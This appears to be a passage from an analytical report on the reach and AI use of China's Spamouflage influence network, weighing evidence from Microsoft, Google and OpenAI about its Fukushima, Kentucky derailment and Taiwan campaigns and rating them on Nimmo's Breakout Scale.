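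There are other ways to reconcile the two documents. The AI-generated content could have been text, although Microsoft's examples of AI content are all images, audio and video. Another Chinese network could have posted AI material about the derailment, since the announcement's list is not limited to Spamouflage. Microsoft gives no example of either.

The report deserves more weight than the announcement because it is more detailed and cites its sources. On that basis, Microsoft's evidence supports the claim that Spamouflage spread conspiracy theories about the Kentucky derailment, but not the claim that it used AI to do so. Microsoft could settle this by publishing one AI-generated item from the campaign and explaining how its analysts identified it.

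## How far the content spread and what analysts made of the AI

Microsoft published no view, share or account counts for either the Fukushima or the Kentucky campaign. The closest figure it gave was "hundreds of posts" in Korean about the wastewater, which measures output rather than readership. The best evidence on reach comes from figures for Spamouflage as a whole and from OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), which describes a few of the network's wastewater articles. This evidence suggests that very few people outside the network saw the material.

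### Rating the two campaigns

Researchers who expose an influence operation seldom know exactly what its operators wanted, so they cannot easily judge whether it worked. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, a 2020 paper from the Brookings Institution, proposed rating operations by what outsiders can observe. Breakout is the point at which content leaves the operation's own accounts and other people pick it up. The scale has six categories:

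1. The content stays in one community on one platform.
2. It spreads in one community across several platforms, or through several communities on one platform.
3. It reaches several communities on several platforms.
4. It leaves social media, and mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

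An operation that posts on many platforms stays in Category Two if only its own fake accounts react to the posts.

Microsoft did not rate the two campaigns, so the ratings here are rough estimates from the public record. The Fukushima campaign fits Category Two because Spamouflage posted on many platforms, but Microsoft reports no case in which real users, journalists or politicians picked up its posts.

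There is no sign that Spamouflage caused the international news coverage of the release, the criticism from South Korea's opposition leader, Lee Jae-myung, or China's ban on Japanese seafood, so these events don't justify a higher rating. The network amplified Lee's statements, and China imposed its ban on the day the release began.

The Kentucky campaign fits Category One or Two. Microsoft cites only two posts, but Spamouflage normally posts on many sites at once, so Category Two is more likely. Both ratings could be too low if people shared the posts in private chats, which researchers cannot see.

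### What Google and OpenAI found

Google's figures cover the whole network on YouTube and the blogging service Blogger. Butler (2024), in *Google disrupted over 10,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity in Q1 2024*, reports that the company disabled more than 57,000 of the network's YouTube channels in 2023, and that 80% of them had no subscribers. Google also suspended more than 900,000 videos, of which over 65% had fewer than 100 views and 30% had none. Almost all engagement with the videos came from other Spamouflage accounts.

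In 2022, over 80% of the videos had fewer than 100 views, a higher share than in 2023, according to Google's *Over 50,000 instances of DRAGONBRIDGE activity disrupted in 2022*. The videos may have found more viewers in 2023, but the operators may also have faked more views, or Google may have taken longer to remove the videos. Most of the network's output on Google's services had no political message, so these figures mainly describe filler and do not show how widely the wastewater or derailment posts were viewed.

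Google found that AI-generated videos and images had not brought significantly more engagement from real viewers. However, Butler cites Mandiant, Google's security subsidiary, which found that a small part of the network did better on other platforms, mainly X. Its accounts posed as US residents, copied posts from real users and joined "follow trains", in which users agree to follow one another. They also used AI-generated images, but because they changed so many tactics at once, nobody can tell how much the images contributed.

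OpenAI found that in late 2023, Spamouflage operators used its models to write a few articles in English, Japanese, Chinese, Korean and Russian accusing Japan of polluting the Pacific with the Fukushima wastewater. It found the articles on platforms including Medium, Blogspot and the Japanese blogging site Ameblo.

OpenAI's finding is the best public evidence that Spamouflage used AI in its campaign against the wastewater release. OpenAI runs the models that produced the text and found the same text online, whereas Microsoft's sentence about "hallmarks" includes no evidence that outsiders can check. OpenAI's finding covers only articles, so it does not show whether the network also generated images. OpenAI's account of Spamouflage does not mention the Kentucky derailment, so it adds nothing to the weak evidence that the operators used AI in that campaign. They could have used another company's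 tools.

The articles had almost no readers. None of the blogs, articles or accounts that OpenAI identified gained many followers or reactions from real people, and apparently only OpenAI's investigators had viewed some of the posts. The company put the operation in Category Two of the scale invented by Nimmo, who had by then joined OpenAI and wrote the report himself. He had also co-written the main Graphika and Meta reports on the network, so much of the public record reflects one expert's judgement.

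AI content was also a minority of what Spamouflage produced. Before and after posting it, many of the accounts published more material that was apparently handmade, some of it in clumsy English. In April 2024 the operators used OpenAI's models to write comments attacking Cai Xia, a Chinese dissident. One account posted the first comment and others in the network posted the replies, but OpenAI saw no real users join in.

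OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) describes the same pattern in five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, none of which rated higher than Category Two. AI let the operators write more text with fewer language errors, but they still had to find an audience for it.

Microsoft, Google and OpenAI all sell generative AI, so they have an interest in finding that its misuse has done little harm. Their conclusions are still credible on this point, because researchers who don't sell AI had been reporting since 2019 that Spamouflage reached tiny audiences.

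### Microsoft's verdict and the reasons for it

Microsoft titled its overview of Chinese AI content "AI surges (but fails to sway)". Its announcement of the report said there was "little evidence" that the efforts had swayed opinion, and listed both the wastewater and the derailment among their topics. Microsoft describes no surveys or other measurements of opinion, so the finding is only that nobody had seen an effect. A large effect is unlikely, since the content appears to have had so few readers.

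Microsoft is slightly less dismissive in the full report, where it says that Chinese campaigns "achieved varying levels of resonance" and that no single formula produced consistent engagement. It does not say which campaigns did better. In the announcement, Microsoft also warns that China's experiments with memes, video and audio "may prove more effective down the line".

Nick Monaco, the MTAC analyst, explained on The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast why Spamouflage posts rarely reach real people. The content is formulaic, and the big platforms have mostly been good at catching it or ranking it lower. Often only the network's own accounts see it. He acknowledged "some instances" of material spreading beyond the network, but did not describe them.

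Some of the operators' precautions may also limit their audience. ASPI found that the inauthentic Twitter accounts attacking the wastewater plan rarely used hashtags such as #Fukushima. The Strategist suggests omitting them may have helped the accounts avoid spam filters, but it would have hidden the posts from anyone following those hashtags.

ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, describes two accounts in *How Distorted Research Found Legitimacy Thanks to Superspreaders* that had posted one link about the wastewater hundreds of times in replies to major Western publications. One account had three followers and the other had 11. Whether or not Spamouflage ran them, its accounts also found that posting repeatedly did little to make up for a lack of followers.

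Monaco said the party's approved wording sounds stilted when propagandists translate it into English or French. A language model can make the same message sound more natural. Operators can also use image generators to make striking pictures for a breaking story, as they did after the Hawaiian fires. Better writing and pictures might persuade more of the people who see a post, but they do little to attract readers to an account that nobody follows.

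### The fake endorsement in Taiwan

Spamouflage's most ambitious use of AI in this period was in Taiwan. Terry Gou, the owner of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, withdrew from the presidential race in November 2023 and did not formally endorse anyone. Days before the vote on 13 January 2024, a fake letter circulated in which he endorsed another candidate. Taiwanese fact-checkers debunked the letter, and Gou's campaign said it would take legal action. On election day, Spamouflage posted videos in which Gou's voice appeared to make the same endorsement.

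Microsoft judged that the voice was probably AI-generated because Gou had made no such statement. The missing statement proves the recording was fake, but a human impressionist could have made it, which may be why Microsoft wrote "likely". YouTube removed the videos before they reached many users, so the case shows more about how quickly YouTube acted than about whether voters would have believed the recording.

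Spamouflage ran a larger campaign in the days before the vote, which also failed. It posted thousands of YouTube videos and comments promoting a false "secret history" of Taiwan's outgoing president, Tsai Ing-wen, using synthetic voices and AI-generated presenters. Butler calls it the network's largest known campaign using generative AI at the time. It drew almost no engagement from real users. Taiwanese newspapers covered it but pointed out how few people had watched.

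### When AI content is more persuasive

On 17 April 2024, two weeks after its report on East Asia, MTAC assessed how Russia, Iran and China had used generative AI. It found that the material had rarely reached many people and had deceived audiences in only a few cases. Fake news stories carrying a real news organisation's logo, a simple and common Russian technique, got several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic video the team had assessed.

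MTAC also identified five conditions that make AI content more persuasive. The table applies them to the two campaigns, but the comparisons are estimates because MTAC did not test either campaign against those conditions.

| Condition | Fukushima wastewater | Kentucky derailment |
|---|---|---|
| A little AI content mixed with authentic material | Partly met: Spamouflage combined some AI content with news of real protests | Unknown: Microsoft identifies no AI content |
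| Audio instead of video | No AI audio reported | No AI audio reported |
| A private setting, such as a phone call or direct message | Mostly public posts | Public posts, as far as is known |
| A crisis or breaking news | Partly met: people were worried, but Japan had announced the release in advance | Weakly met: the posts began about a week after the accident |
| Unfamiliar people or situations | Partly met: few readers could judge the science | Met: few Americans knew the town |

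The reasoning behind the conditions is plausible. In public, one sceptical user can point out a fake to everyone else, but someone who receives one in a private message has to judge it alone. People are also better at spotting a fake video of a president, whom they have seen hundreds of times, than one of a local official.

The Kentucky case clearly meets only the last condition. The posts appeared after firefighters had put out the fire and CSX had named a cause, so Spamouflage missed the hours when frightened residents had little reliable information. The wastewater campaign was better suited to AI content because it dealt with a technical subject and a real public dispute. But the conditions mainly concern deception, and much of the known AI imagery about the release, such as pictures of Godzilla, was satire that nobody would mistake for a photograph.

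The conditions come from analysts' experience, not an experiment. Microsoft does not say how many incidents it examined or give engagement figures for them. Its example for breaking news is Spamouflage's Maui fire images, but it gives no evidence that they deceived many people. For audio, it cites fake recordings of a Slovak politician and a journalist, not the Gou recording.

### Spamouflage and other Chinese operations since 2024

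Spamouflage was still posting in late 2026. *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that accounts linked to the network were questioning the integrity of American elections before the November midterms. Four of them posed as supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement.

Another account had more than 200,000 followers and presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture. Graphika could not determine whether someone had hijacked it or its owner had sold it. Those followers may have followed it for other content, so their number is a poor guide to the audience for its political posts. The story does not mention AI.

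Darren Linvill, co-director of the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, said there was "no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation". He called the network "famously bad at mimicking real Americans". He thought it had been more effective at silencing people, because its accounts very often harass members of the Chinese diaspora.

The Breakout Scale can miss the serious harm of harassment, because abuse can hurt its target even if nobody else reads it. The comments about Cai Xia attracted no real replies, but she could still have seen them. This is a good reason not to dismiss Spamouflage as a whole, though it does not make the wastewater or derailment posts more influential.

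Other Chinese operations have used AI more extensively. In early 2025 OpenAI disrupted one that generated anti-American articles in Spanish, according to Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025). A few months later, the company found Chinese propagandists using ChatGPT to write social media posts and performance reviews of that work for their bosses, according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). The reviews suggest that operators must satisfy their managers as well as an audience, which may help explain why campaigns with few readers continue.

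OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two more groups of accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI did not attribute either group to Spamouflage. One blamed data centres for rising electricity bills, and its operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. The other attacked American tariffs and technology policy.

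OpenAI put the tariff campaign in Category One and said most of its posts had little or no observable engagement. It also found no meaningful breakout for the data centre campaign. OpenAI had a stake in the subject as an AI company that depends on data centres, but it rated the campaigns' impact as low, so it does not appear to have exaggerated the threat.

The same report describes an earlier case in which an individual associated with Chinese law enforcement tried to use ChatGPT to plan "cyber special operations" against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI had also found that such operations emphasised Chinese open-weight models, which operators can download and run on their own computers. OpenAI cannot see what people do with those models, so its reports probably cover a shrinking share of the activity.

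AI may also be helping Chinese operators avoid some of the mistakes that used to give them away. Spamouflage's memes about William Lai in December 2023 used the wrong characters for Taiwan. *China's Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes a post on a Chinese content farm, a site that publishes articles in bulk, that avoided this error but accidentally included part of an AI prompt. The prompt asked for an article in traditional characters for Taiwanese readers. Someone deleted it within two minutes, but researchers found it in the post's editing history.

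### The case for concern

Campaigns with few readers could still be useful as tests. OpenAI argues that the operators in its June 2026 cases were trying out messages opposing American AI infrastructure. The data centre group's planning report provides some direct evidence for this, as it discussed repeatedly testing topics, formats and audiences on Facebook. Spamouflage may do the same, but the planning report came from a different operation. Operators also learn little about how well a message works from a post with no real readers, although they can learn what a platform will remove.

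Analysts also worry that AI makes influence campaigns cheaper to produce. In the Graphika report *Cheap Tricks*, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) found that AI had made these campaigns faster and larger. Axios reported in *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that leaked documents suggest GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, was using generative AI to build operations aimed at Taiwan and Hong Kong. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but whether they influence public opinion remains an open question.

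Better distribution could matter more than better content. Linvill and his colleague Patrick Warren studied Storm-1516, a Russian operation with no known connection to Spamouflage despite the similar Microsoft label. It pays or uses influencers to introduce invented stories to communities likely to believe them. The researchers followed 11 false stories about luxury purchases by Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and his wife by searching for words such as "Cartier" that people had hardly ever used in posts about him before.

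Linvill said in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) that in the week after each story appeared, an average of about 8% of posts on X about Zelensky were about that story. The figure doesn't show whether people believed the stories, but changing what people discuss can be valuable in itself. Spamouflage has not shown a comparable ability to do this. If it began using trusted influencers, its low engagement in 2023 would be a poor guide to its future reach.

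AI chatbots could eventually help Spamouflage spread its claims despite its lack of human readers. In October 2026, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated false claims from a Russia-linked video about a US Senate candidate, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Spamouflage posts the same article on many sites, which might make chatbots more likely to repeat it, since they can retrieve pages that no person has visited. That is a reason to watch what chatbots repeat about subjects such as Fukushima, although the October case involved a different operation and country.
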